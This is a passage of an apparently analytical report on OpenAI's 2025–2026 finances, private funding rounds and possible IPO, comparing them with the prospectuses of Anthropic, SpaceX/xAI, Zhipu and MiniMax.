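Research and development, at 56% of the total, cost more than OpenAI took in from customers. Zitron and Ars Technica both think this spending went mainly to training new models. The $10.6 billion paid to Microsoft supports that view, since OpenAI rents the computers it trains on from Microsoft. But research and development must also include researchers' pay and failed experiments, so the cost of training alone is unknown.

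OpenAI would have lost $1.7 billion in 2025 even without any spending on research and development. This contradicts, at least for that year, the common defense that the company would be profitable if it stopped training new models. Rolfes reports that OpenAI internally projects that it will break even in 2026 if training costs are excluded, but outsiders cannot check this because the reports on this year's quarters do not break costs down by type. Even if the projection comes true, the defense is fairly weak. Customers can switch to a rival with better models, so OpenAI probably has to keep training to keep its revenue.

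Cost of revenue is what OpenAI pays to deliver its products. Much of it is inference, which means running finished models to answer users. Four fifths of the cost of revenue went to Microsoft. Rolfes describes everything OpenAI paid Microsoft as computing, but he also mentions that OpenAI gives Microsoft a share of its revenue, capped at $38 billion through 2030, so some of the $6 billion may be that share.

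In 2025 OpenAI also received $867 million from SoftBank and $303 million from Microsoft, both of which are shareholders. If these payments were all for products, they made up 9% of its revenue. A buyer of the shares would want to know how much of the demand comes from companies with a stake in OpenAI's success.

The cost most often missing from the headlines is the shares OpenAI gives its staff. The "adjusted" operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter excludes this cost, which came to another $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which relays the *Journal*'s reporting. Adding the two gives $13.5 billion, the loss the *Financial Times* reported. Pay in shares is a real cost to the other shareholders because each new share reduces their percentage of the company.

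### Did margins fall or rise?

OpenAI's adjusted gross margin is the percentage of revenue left to pay for training, marketing and everything else after the direct cost of serving customers. Babu and Rooprai cite a report by The Information that this margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 because the cost of inference rose fourfold.

The audited accounts show the opposite trend. The margin calculated from revenue minus cost of revenue rose from 28% in 2024 to 43% in 2025.

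Both can be correct if they include different costs. A margin of 33% implies direct costs of $8.8 billion in 2025, compared with $7.5 billion in the accounts. For 2024, a margin of 40% implies $2.2 billion, compared with $2.65 billion. The implied costs rose about fourfold, as did inference spending according to The Information, so the adjusted margin probably follows inference spending closely. It might include the cost of serving people who use ChatGPT for free, which the accounts might place under sales and marketing, but this is a guess because the reports do not explain the adjustment. Without an explanation, the fall to 33% is weak evidence that OpenAI's business got worse in 2025.

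### Is $600 billion a cut from $1.4 trillion?

In 2025 Altman said that OpenAI was committed to spending $1.4 trillion on 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, which would use as much power as about 25 million US homes. In February 2026 a source told Babu and Rooprai that OpenAI was aiming to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030. Rolfes describes the later figure as a revision of OpenAI's earlier account of its spending.

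The $1.4 trillion and $600 billion figures cover different periods. Nolan (2026), in *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance*, says the $1.4 trillion runs through 2033. Spread evenly over the eight years from 2026, that is $175 billion a year, or $875 billion by the end of 2030. The true amount by 2030 would likely be lower, because data centers take years to build and the heaviest spending would come late. The figures may also cover different costs. Altman was talking about the price of developing the capacity, and data center owners might pay part of that at first and recover it through rent. The $600 billion was OpenAI's own spending. The drop from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion therefore reflects a shorter period, perhaps a narrower definition, and probably some real cut.

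If there was a cut, it did not last. OpenAI expected its computing deals to cost about $750 billion through 2030, according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), which summarizes reporting by The Information. A company presentation from July put the cost of computing power and infrastructure at $856 billion by the end of 2030, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*, which summarizes a *Financial Times* report. Because it includes "infrastructure", this category may be broader than the one in February. Even so, $600 billion is probably much too low a figure for OpenAI's computing bill.

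The presentation also forecast total revenue of $840 billion for 2026 to 2030 and negative free cash flow (cash burn that includes investment in equipment) of $278 billion. If these two figures and the computing figure all cover the same years, computing would cost about $16 billion more than OpenAI's total revenue. The other $262 billion of the shortfall would go on other costs, such as salaries, marketing and new devices.

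How binding these plans are matters as much as their size. OpenAI can lower a spending target if sales disappoint, but under a "take-or-pay" contract it must pay for capacity whether or not it uses it. Reporters have not published the terms of enough of OpenAI's deals to show how much of the total falls into each category.

### How far $60 billion would go

OpenAI would need to sell about 6% of itself at a $1 trillion valuation to raise the $60 billion that Reuters' sources mentioned. How long the money would last depends on how fast OpenAI burns cash, and the company's forecasts of its cash burn have changed a lot within a year.

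In February, OpenAI expected to burn $25 billion in cash in 2026, according to 杨. By July, Rolfes was using company projections of about $27 billion for 2026 and $63 billion for 2027. On 1 December, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported new figures of $45 billion for 2026 and $40 billion for 2027.

OpenAI's forecast for 2026 is now 80% above its February plan, but the total for 2026 and 2027 has fallen from $90 billion to $85 billion. The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *OpenAI, adding it up*, puts the old 2027 forecast lower, at $57 billion, which would make the old total at least $82 billion. OpenAI is spending the money sooner and expects higher revenue to cover more of its 2027 costs.

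On the July projection for 2027, $60 billion would last about eleven months. On the December one it would last eighteen.

The December projection assumes that revenue triples from $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). Starting from $4.2 billion a month, revenue would have to grow by about 11% every month of the year, after two months of no growth. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, OpenAI would take in $35 billion less than planned. If its serving costs fell in proportion, at the 33% margin, burn would rise by about $12 billion, to $52 billion. If it had to pay for the computing power anyway, burn could reach $75 billion, and $60 billion would last less than ten months.

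OpenAI does not need money from an IPO yet. It had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, 杨 reports. If it burns $45 billion this year, after only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, it will use an average of almost $14 billion in each of the other three. That would leave at least about $86 billion at the end of December. After burning another $40 billion in 2027, it would still have over $45 billion without an IPO. The *Financial Times* reported in September that OpenAI was on track to use up the $122 billion it raised in March by 2028, which fits this estimate reasonably well.

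OpenAI needs much more money over five years than one IPO could raise. It began 2026 with about $25 billion in cash and raised another $122 billion in March. Its projected cash burn through 2030 is $278 billion, which leaves $131 billion to find even if it spends all its cash. An IPO of $60 billion would supply less than half of that. OpenAI would have to sell more shares later or borrow, and the *Financial Times* reported that borrowing is expensive for it because the major agencies have not given it a credit rating.

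Judging by its accounts, OpenAI has reason to want access to public investors but no reason to hurry. The accounts also make the cost of capital a less likely explanation for its reported refusal to list below $1 trillion. Raising $60 billion at the March valuation of $852 billion would mean selling 7% of the company. Holding out for $1 trillion would save existing owners about 1% of it, worth some $10 billion, which is only about three months of cash burn at the 2027 rate. The $1 trillion valuation probably matters to Altman for some reason beyond the extra shares.

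### The skeptics and OpenAI's answer

The best-known estimate of OpenAI's funding gap comes from the bank HSBC. Nolan reported in January that HSBC projected OpenAI would be $207 billion short by 2030, even if its revenue reached $213 billion by then. Zitron is gloomier, writing that he is not sure how OpenAI can reach "any kind of sustainability or profitability".

OpenAI's own forecast of $278 billion is larger than the funding gap HSBC estimated. The two calculations may treat some items differently, but the company agrees that it will need a huge amount of outside money. The disagreement is over whether its spending will produce enough revenue to keep investors funding it.

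OpenAI has pointed investors to its growth and hopes to be profitable by 2030. Its operating loss fell from 237% of revenue in 2024 to 160% in 2025. Excluding share-based pay, the operating loss fell from 150% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 109% in the third. Brockman said in November that OpenAI's business serving companies had doubled in the third quarter, according to 金融界.

These percentages are encouraging, but they improved while the company's losses grew. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by $3.3 billion and costs, excluding staff shares, rose by $4.1 billion, or $1.24 for each new dollar of revenue. That figure has to fall below $1 for the loss to shrink. The trend favors OpenAI, since the equivalent figure for 2025 was about $2.30 (including staff shares).

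OpenAI's forecasting record supports the skeptics. The company now expects $35 billion of revenue in 2026, about 16%, or roughly $5 billion, above an earlier forecast. But its cash burn is $20 billion above plan, so some $25 billion more cash is going out than it had budgeted. 杨 attributes the outflow mainly to computing contracts and hardware development, including a custom AI chip called Jalapeno. Some of that spending may earn a return later, but investors have good reason to add a margin for error to the $40 billion forecast for 2027.

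Rolfes disputes some skeptics' argument that OpenAI's spending obligations will force it to list soon. He says they confuse commitments spread over many years with the cash OpenAI burns in one year, and that no loan condition requires a listing. He wrote when the forecast cash burn for 2026 was still $27 billion, but his point still holds at $45 billion, because the money from March alone would cover 2.7 years at that rate.

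### What the leaks leave out

An auditor has checked OpenAI's totals for 2025, so the main doubt concerns the parts of the accounts that reporters have not published. Audited accounts normally include long notes on when the company counts a sale as revenue, what it owes and when, and its dealings with shareholders, but outsiders have seen only a few lines of OpenAI's accounts. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, reserved judgment on figures she had not seen herself and suspected there were "many more unknowns".

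The 2026 figures need more caution because OpenAI chose what to show investors, and the people who passed it on chose what to show reporters. Dey (2026) noted in *OpenAI expects to burn through almost $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* that Reuters could not immediately verify the five-year burn forecast. The $70 billion episode shows that even accurate reporting can mislead. Nobody appears to have invented the number, and several news organizations reported it correctly, but readers got the wrong idea of OpenAI's revenue because they did not know how it was calculated.

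No published leak shows what it costs to serve free users, how much revenue depends on a few large customers, or how many years OpenAI expects its chips to last, which affects how much of their price is counted as a cost each year. The most serious omission is a schedule of the payments OpenAI cannot cancel. Anthropic had to disclose $518 billion of future cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations in its IPO prospectus, as Mills noted in September. For OpenAI, the public has only targets, totals and forecasts, ranging from $600 billion to $1.4 trillion.

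## What private investors paid for OpenAI shares

Some private investors in OpenAI have seen more of its finances than the public has. They valued the company at $157 billion in October 2024 and at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, about eight times as much. OpenAI could list at more than $1 trillion if public investors would pay as much as private investors did in the latest round, but private prices are a poor guide to public ones, and that round also had warning signs.

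### The price round by round

The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) lists the main funding rounds up to March 2026. SoftBank published the terms of its purchases in *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) and *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026).

| Date | Shares sold | Pre-money | Post-money | Main buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
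| March 2025 | $40 billion, new | $260 billion | $300 billion | SoftBank |
| October 2025 | $6.6 billion, existing | $500 billion | $500 billion | Outside investors |
| March 2026 | $122 billion, new | $730 billion | $852 billion | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank |
| November 2026, still open | About $11 billion of a planned $20 billion, new | $1.25 trillion, or slightly less | $1.25 trillion, or slightly more | Coatue, investors from the United Arab Emirates, SoftBank |

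SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the $500 billion price came from a secondary sale, in which existing owners sell their shares to other investors. OpenAI received no money from the sale, so its valuation was the same before and after.

OpenAI put the March 2026 round together in two steps. In late February it announced $110 billion, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. It then added about $12 billion from other investors. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026), the investors leading this second part included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and the asset manager T. Rowe Price.

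Headlines that compare one post-money valuation with the next overstate how much the shares gained, because the later valuation includes newly invested money. OpenAI's valuation rose 70%, from $500 billion in October to $852 billion, but $122 billion of that increase was new investment. Someone who already owned shares in October gained 46%, because the valuation before the new investment was $730 billion.

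### How the autumn round shrank

In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking $30 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, according to the *Financial Times*, as cited by Faisal. Two investors put the opening price at $1.5 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026).

By 25 October, OpenAI had lowered the valuation it was asking for to $1.25 trillion but still hoped to raise up to $30 billion, with the investment firm Coatue and investors from the United Arab Emirates in the lead, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*. On 6 November, Bloomberg's sources said that OpenAI had received about $11 billion and would receive the rest within weeks, for a total of at most $20 billion, according to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元*.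 By 1 December, the rest of the money had not arrived, and OpenAI had given investors more time to commit.

(CNBC reported a total of $15 billion on 12 November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The *Financial Times* still had about $11 billion nearly three weeks later. CNBC may have counted promises as well as payments.)

The lower price of $1.25 trillion is close to the $1.2 trillion investors had offered in mid-September, so OpenAI mostly gave up its own markup. The shortfall in the amount raised is worse news. In January, Bloomberg's *Amazon in Talks to Invest $50 Billion in OpenAI, Expand Ties* (2026) described a round of up to $100 billion, and the March round raised $122 billion. This time OpenAI had collected little more than a third of its original target, even after cutting the price.

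Investors gave several reasons for holding back. According to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026), they were frustrated by how little OpenAI disclosed about its finances and worried about its cash burn. AI stocks were also falling. From November, anyone who wanted to own shares in a frontier AI developer could buy them in Anthropic, which had just listed at $1.5 trillion, and sell them on any trading day. An investor who had backed both developers told the *Financial Times* that Anthropic's listing had hurt OpenAI more than anyone else.

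It is unclear whether the $1.25 trillion valuation is pre-money or post-money. Reuters and 杨 gave the figure without saying which. *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026) explains the term "pre-money" when discussing the round, which weakly suggests that the figure is pre-money. Friar told CNBC that the valuation was almost one and a half times March's, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026), which fits both readings. The distinction matters little, because the two readings differ by less than 2% even if OpenAI sells the full $20 billion.

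By a rough estimate, an IPO at $1 trillion would put the March investors 16% up, while the autumn investors would have lost a fifth of their money within months. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), its contract with OpenAI, gives a number of shares and their total cost, which works out at $687.69 a share. At that price, a valuation of $852 billion implies about 1.24 billion shares. If that number has not changed much since March, the autumn investors paid about $1,000 a share, and the IPO would price the shares at about $800.

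### Few buyers, with reasons of their own

Three companies provided 90% of the money in the March round, and the first $11 billion of the autumn round bought less than 1% of OpenAI. A private price only has to suit a handful of buyers, and they are the ones who value the company most highly. Investors who think OpenAI is worth only $600 billion don't buy. They have no shares to sell and no practical way to bet against the price, so their opinion doesn't affect it. In a $60 billion IPO, OpenAI would need far more buyers and would have to sell to some who value it less.

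Many of the buyers also gain from a high price on the shares they already own. Reuters and 杨 together name seven investors in the autumn round, and at least five (SoftBank, MGX, Coatue, T. Rowe Price and Andreessen Horowitz) had also joined in March. SoftBank is the clearest case. It expected to own about 13% of OpenAI after its latest purchases, and it revalues the stake every quarter and books the change as a gain or loss. At the autumn price, its stake would be worth roughly $50 billion more than at the March price, a difference several times the size of the whole first close. SoftBank would therefore have had a motive to pay the autumn price even if it doubted that OpenAI was worth that much, though it may well have believed it was.

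Sales to individual investors are the best private-market test of wider demand. Individuals put $3 billion into the March round, according to The Next Web (2026), and OpenAI was working with banks in November to sell to them again. This time, one financial adviser told the *Financial Times* that none of the adviser's wealthy clients was interested and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. One adviser's clients are a tiny sample, but they resemble IPO buyers more closely than SoftBank does.

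### What the new investors get for their money

Private investors usually buy preferred shares, which come with rights that ordinary (common) shares lack. In SoftBank's 2025 deal, these rights included a "1x liquidation preference". If someone buys OpenAI or it closes down, holders of the preferred shares can get their original investment back before common shareholders receive anything.

This right inflates a company's valuation. Suppose a company with 90 common shares sells 10 preferred shares at $10 each, giving it a headline valuation of 100 × $10 = $1,000. Suppose also that a buyer is equally likely to later pay $1,000 or only $300 for the company.

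- If the buyer pays $1,000, the preferred shareholders get their 10%, which is $100, and the common shareholders get $900.
- If the buyer pays $300, the preferred shareholders take back their $100 first, and the common shareholders get $200.

The preferred shareholders get $100 either way, so $10 is a fair price for each of their shares. But the whole company is worth $650, the average of $1,000 and $300. The headline figure is 54% too high because it values the 90 unprotected shares at the price of a protected one.

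Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, measured this effect in 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They collected the terms of each class of shares from legal filings and used a financial model to value each class separately. On average, the reported valuation was 48% above the combined value of all the classes, and in 14 companies it was more than double. The headline price was on average 56% above the value of common shares. By the model's estimates, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

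The biggest distortions came from rights stronger than a 1x preference. Gornall and Strebulaev found that recent investors in 15% of the companies had a guaranteed return in an IPO, which the company would typically have to honor by giving them extra shares. In 24% of the companies, recent investors could veto an IPO if the price was too low, and in 30% they had a claim ahead of all other investors. An earlier version of the study found that all 116 companies it covered were overvalued, according to Stanford GSB (2017).

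The study's 48% average is a poor basis for adjusting OpenAI's valuation, which it would reduce from $1.25 trillion to about $845 billion. The fair values in the study are estimates from a model, and the average covers companies with very different terms, most of them a tiny fraction of OpenAI's size. The known terms of OpenAI's shares also look fairly mild. SoftBank's preferred shares turn into common shares automatically in an IPO, so the liquidation preference protects it only if OpenAI is sold or fails. Few companies could afford to buy OpenAI, and regulators might well object if one tried. The preference therefore matters mainly if OpenAI fails, and it probably inflates the headline valuation by well under 48%.

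But some of the terms aren't public. Amazon's contract gives it the same protection against dilution as other investors in the March round, but it's unclear from the contract whether that protection covers a later sale of shares at a lower price. The terms of the autumn round are unpublished. If its investors were guaranteed their money back in an IPO, a listing at $1 trillion would leave them 20% short, and OpenAI would owe them extra shares worth about $4 billion on a $20 billion round. Other shareholders could easily bear that. A veto would be a much bigger obstacle, because it could stop OpenAI from listing below $1.25 trillion. Nobody has reported such a veto, and the S-1 would have to disclose one.

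### Money in installments

A post-money valuation counts all the money that investors have promised, even if some of it arrives much later or never. SoftBank agreed to pay its $30 billion for the March round in equal installments in April, July and October. Amazon paid $15 billion upfront and promised $35 billion more. So at least $55 billion had not yet been paid when OpenAI announced that it had closed the $122 billion round.

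The size of SoftBank's 2025 investment depended on whether OpenAI restructured its for-profit business in time. If it had not, SoftBank's second payment would have fallen from as much as $30 billion to $10 billion, and OpenAI's valuation would have been $280 billion instead of $300 billion. OpenAI did restructure, and SoftBank completed the investment that December, as Zawya reported.

SoftBank borrowed the whole of its July installment, according to *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). This shows that one of OpenAI's most important buyers was close to the limit of its own cash and may have less to spend in an IPO.

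### Did Amazon's money depend on an IPO?

Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) describes a contract under which Amazon could buy $35 billion of OpenAI shares whenever it liked until the end of 2028, but would have to buy them if OpenAI went public or reached a technological milestone. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) was therefore only partly right to report that this $35 billion was contingent on one of those two events. Amazon blacked out the definition of the milestone in the published contract.

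No IPO was necessary in the end. Amazon paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the other $21.3 billion by the end of July, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026). Shopifreaks writes as if milestones had released the money, but Amazon may simply have chosen to pay. A milestone would have obliged it to buy all the remaining shares within five business days of hearing about it. Amazon bought them in two parts, which suggests that at least the first part was voluntary. (Another possibility is that the law at first allowed it to buy only some of the shares.)

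Amazon could wait to see how OpenAI did before choosing whether to buy more shares at the March price of $687.69 each. In effect, its first $15 billion bought both shares and a valuable long-dated option, so the headline price overstates what it paid for the shares alone.

Under its contract with Amazon, OpenAI would also have received up to $35 billion from the company if it had gone public in the spring, in addition to the money it raised from the public. When *The New York Times* reported in late June that OpenAI was leaning toward a 2027 IPO, Amazon had yet to pay at least $21.3 billion of this. By August OpenAI had received the full amount without an IPO. That made waiting easier, though OpenAI had evidently begun to lean toward a delay before the last payment arrived.

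### When the supplier is also the investor

Amazon owns part of OpenAI and also sells it computing power. On the day Amazon agreed to invest, the two companies signed a cloud services deal, and OpenAI agreed to use 2 gigawatts of capacity based on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Much of Amazon's $50 billion investment may therefore return to it as payment for computing. Nvidia is in a similar position, because OpenAI's data centers run largely on Nvidia's chips.

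Critics call this circular financing and say it inflates demand. A supplier gives a customer money, the customer spends it on the supplier's products, and the supplier reports growing sales. Shareholders may take these sales as proof of growing demand for computing power, even though the supplier partly paid for them. The sales may stop if the supplier stops investing.

The arrangement can also inflate the price of OpenAI's shares. Suppose Amazon invests $50 and OpenAI spends all of it on computing that costs Amazon $35 to provide. Amazon has then given up $35 for shares priced at $50, so it breaks even if they are worth only $35. It can therefore afford to pay up to 43% more than it thinks the shares are worth. An ordinary investor in an IPO doesn't earn this profit from selling computing to OpenAI.

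This reasoning assumes that OpenAI would not have bought the computing without the investment, which defenders of these deals dispute. OpenAI needs the capacity to serve real users, and RTÉ reported that it had already signed a large computing deal with Amazon in November 2025, months before Amazon invested. On this view, Amazon would have earned the profit anyway, so its $50 billion is really at risk. Amazon also has to build the capacity it sells. RTÉ puts the cost at more than $40 billion a gigawatt, so 2 gigawatts would cost over $80 billion, though Amazon's own chips may be cheaper than most.

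The truth is probably in between. Amazon and OpenAI negotiated the investment and the larger computing deal together, and Amazon's promise to invest would have lapsed if the companies had ended their agreement to offer OpenAI's models through Amazon. That is hard to square with two independent decisions. But the criticism is stronger for OpenAI's share price than for demand. Amazon and Nvidia provided $80 billion of the March round, or about two thirds of it. The same $80 billion is only about a tenth of what OpenAI expects to spend on computing through 2030. (The proportion is higher in the first year or two, since the suppliers' money came early and most of the bills come later.)

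### Selling staff shares without a listing

OpenAI pays its staff partly in shares, which are hard to sell while the company is private. Employees who want to use their shares to buy a house first need to find a buyer for them. Giving employees a way to sell has traditionally been one of the main reasons successful young companies go public.

A secondary sale lets a company's staff sell shares without an IPO. The company finds investors, agrees on a price with them and limits how much staff can sell. OpenAI's $6.6 billion sale in October 2025 valued the company at $500 billion, and press reports at the time described the sellers as current and former employees. OpenAI published no accounts, and the sellers avoided the lock-up that would probably have kept them from selling for months after an IPO.

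The October price may be better evidence of OpenAI's value than the higher prices that followed. Employees generally hold shares without special protections, much like the ones the public would buy. If that was true here, the $500 billion did not include the value of a liquidation preference. No buyer was known to be getting a computing contract in return, either. But the price is more than a year old, and OpenAI's revenue was much lower then.

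Secondary sales can delay an IPO, but they get harder to rely on as a company grows. OpenAI's pay in shares cost $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a sale as big as the one in October 2025 would absorb only about seven or eight months' worth of new staff shares. The money also has to come from the same small group of investors that OpenAI asks to fund its losses, and OpenAI receives none of what they spend on employees' shares. That hardly mattered in March, when investors offered more than OpenAI had first sought. In December, with $9 billion of the autumn round still to find, OpenAI and its employees would be competing for the same buyers.

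## Why frontier AI developers turned to public markets in 2026

While OpenAI looked for private buyers, four of its competitors went public. Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong a day apart in January 2026. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, listed in June after buying the AI developer xAI, and Anthropic listed in November. Each had to publish a prospectus containing the kind of figures that outsiders still lack for OpenAI.

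A prospectus is better evidence than a leak because, under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a US IPO can sue if the prospectus contains a false statement or a misleading omission about something important. The company is usually liable even for an honest mistake, but its directors and banks can avoid liability if they show that they checked with reasonable care.

This protection has gaps. An auditor must check the annual accounts, but Anthropic's 2026 results come from unaudited interim statements (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The lists of risks are a poor guide to what managers expect, because warnings help a company defend itself in court and its lawyers therefore include nearly everything. The law also requires a company to disclose how it will use the money, which it often does in very broad terms, but the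 company doesn't have to explain why it chose to list, so readers have to infer the motive.

### What made up Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Prokerala's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). In the first half of 2026 alone it took in $16.3 billion, and reported a net loss of $80.7 billion. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, breaks the loss down:

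- Operating loss: $0.7 billion
- Higher accounting value of convertible notes and similar instruments: $72.4 billion
- Other noncash charges on financial instruments: $8.7 billion

(These add up to about $1.1 billion more than the net loss. Interest that Anthropic earned on its cash might explain the difference.)

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 on a note that converts into 10 shares, and the share price then rises from $10 to $18. The note is now worth $180. Accounting rules treat the extra $80 as a loss to the company, even though the company has paid out no money. Anthropic's reported loss was so large mainly because its valuation had risen so fast. OpenAI's $41.55 billion charge in 2025 had a similar cause.

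Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in those six months. That figure somewhat overstates the strength of the business, because Anthropic attributed part of the improvement to the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers, and such gains can reverse. It also excludes equipment purchases. Still, very little of the $80.7 billion reflects the cost of running Claude.

The operating results are more useful, and they moved around a lot. The first-quarter figures here are the half-year totals minus the second quarter.

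| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $1.7 billion loss |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $1.0 billion profit |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion loss |

Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss on $5 billion spent on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones, and $2 billion of noncash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. But Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million.

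### Bills for decades, customers for a month

Anthropic's largest financial risk is its spending commitments. Rijo reports that by early November the company had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The payments are spread over roughly two decades and include about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud business.

Other published totals are lower. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), in Fortune, gave $441 billion. A day earlier, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) had given a higher figure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic left the full total blank in its October filing, so these writers probably counted different sets of contracts.

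Spread evenly over twenty years, the $895.4 billion in payments would be about $45 billion a year, well below Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion ($17 billion times four). But the payments will be uneven. One equipment lease alone costs $125.2 billion over five years, or about $25 billion a year.

Anthropic's customers have committed to much less than Anthropic has committed to its infrastructure suppliers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that customers can leave at any time. Usage-based sales made up 80% of first-half revenue, according to Franzen, while some infrastructure contracts require Anthropic to pay for years even if it doesn't use the capacity. Missing certain payments could put Anthropic in default on other agreements, so a bad year for sales could quickly lead to defaults on several contracts.

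Anthropic also warned investors of less ordinary risks. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reported its warning that no single insurer might be able to cover an AI catastrophe. Anthropic also disclosed an October demand for information from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law. In the November amendment, it added that its models "may imminently" speed up AI progress enough to meet a threshold in its own safety policy, which would trigger extra safety rules. This warning is probably more than lawyers' caution, because it is more specific than most and Anthropic added it within a week of its first public filing.

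### SpaceX, Zhipu and MiniMax

SpaceX's AI losses in 2025 exceeded the profit from Starlink, its satellite internet service. Starlink made an operating profit of $4.4 billion, according to Huxiu's *SpaceX公布招股书，目标估值高达2万亿美元* (2026). The AI segment, made up of xAI and the social network X, lost $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion. It also accounted for $12.7 billion of the company's $20.7 billion in capital spending that year, according to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026).

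Spending then accelerated. Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that SpaceX spent $7.7 billion on AI infrastructure in the first quarter of 2026, and that its cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion. At that rate, the remaining cash would have lasted about five months. SpaceX also owed $29.1 billion. It listed "expansion of our AI compute infrastructure" among its planned uses of the IPO money, as quoted in *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). Investors were also investing in a plan to put AI computers in orbit, which SpaceX did not expect to begin before 2028.

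To help offset its AI losses, SpaceX rents computers to Anthropic, which agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. The annual total of $15 billion is nearly five times the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's AI segment. Some of the money Anthropic raised from public investors in November will therefore go to SpaceX.

Zhipu and MiniMax are far smaller than the American companies. Each raised between $500 million and $700 million and planned to spend most of it on research and development. Zhipu had revenue of about 312 million yuan ($43 million) in 2024 and spent seven times as much on research and development. MiniMax had revenue of $53 million in the first nine months of 2025 and a net loss of $512 million, though much of that loss, like Anthropic's, came from revaluing investors' rights. Their main risks also differ. In January 2025 the US government put Zhipu on a trade blacklist that restricts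 its access to American chips, and Disney and other film studios were suing MiniMax over copyright.

The two Chinese listings are weak evidence of OpenAI's reasons for going public. Chinese startup investors often have the right to demand their money back if a company fails to list by an agreed date, so a Chinese developer may have to meet a deadline that an American one does not face. A listing to raise half a billion dollars also does not show that private investors cannot supply a hundred billion.

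### Cash for staff and early backers

When Anthropic submitted its confidential draft in June, Fortune (2026) gave two reasons for the American listings: they offer access to the widest possible range of investors, and they make it easier for early backers and employees to sell their shares.

The front page of a prospectus offers a partial check on the second reason, because it lists the shares sold by the company separately from those sold by existing owners. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, lists 801 million shares from the company and 24 million, or 2.9% of the total, from existing owners. At $74 a share, the middle of the expected price range, Anthropic would have received about $59 billion and the existing owners about $1.75 billion. OpenAI's private share sale of October 2025 gave its staff almost four times what Anthropic's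 existing owners would have received. The banks' option on extra Anthropic shares later grew from 124 million shares to 147 million, which suggests that Anthropic enlarged its offering. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names no selling shareholders on its front page.

Huxiu reports that SpaceX reserved some IPO shares for employees and let them sell these without a lock-up. Employees had to buy the shares, so the arrangement mostly offered them a chance at a quick gain. It did not directly free them to sell the shares they already held.

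Based on these numbers, insiders did not use the IPOs to cash out immediately, but the numbers are much weaker evidence about later sales. Most insiders cannot sell until their lock-ups end, after which they can sell to anyone on the exchange. If staff and early backers own even a tenth of a $1 trillion company, their shares are worth $100 billion, far more than the usual buyers of staff shares could buy in private sales.

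This explains why OpenAI has to list eventually, but not why it would list in 2026. Employees who sold shares in 2025 can wait another year, and OpenAI has shown that it can arrange a private sale when staff want to sell. If OpenAI's prospectus shows insiders selling a large part of the IPO, say a quarter, the explanation will deserve more weight than it does based on Anthropic's and SpaceX's offerings.

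### Paying for acquisitions with shares

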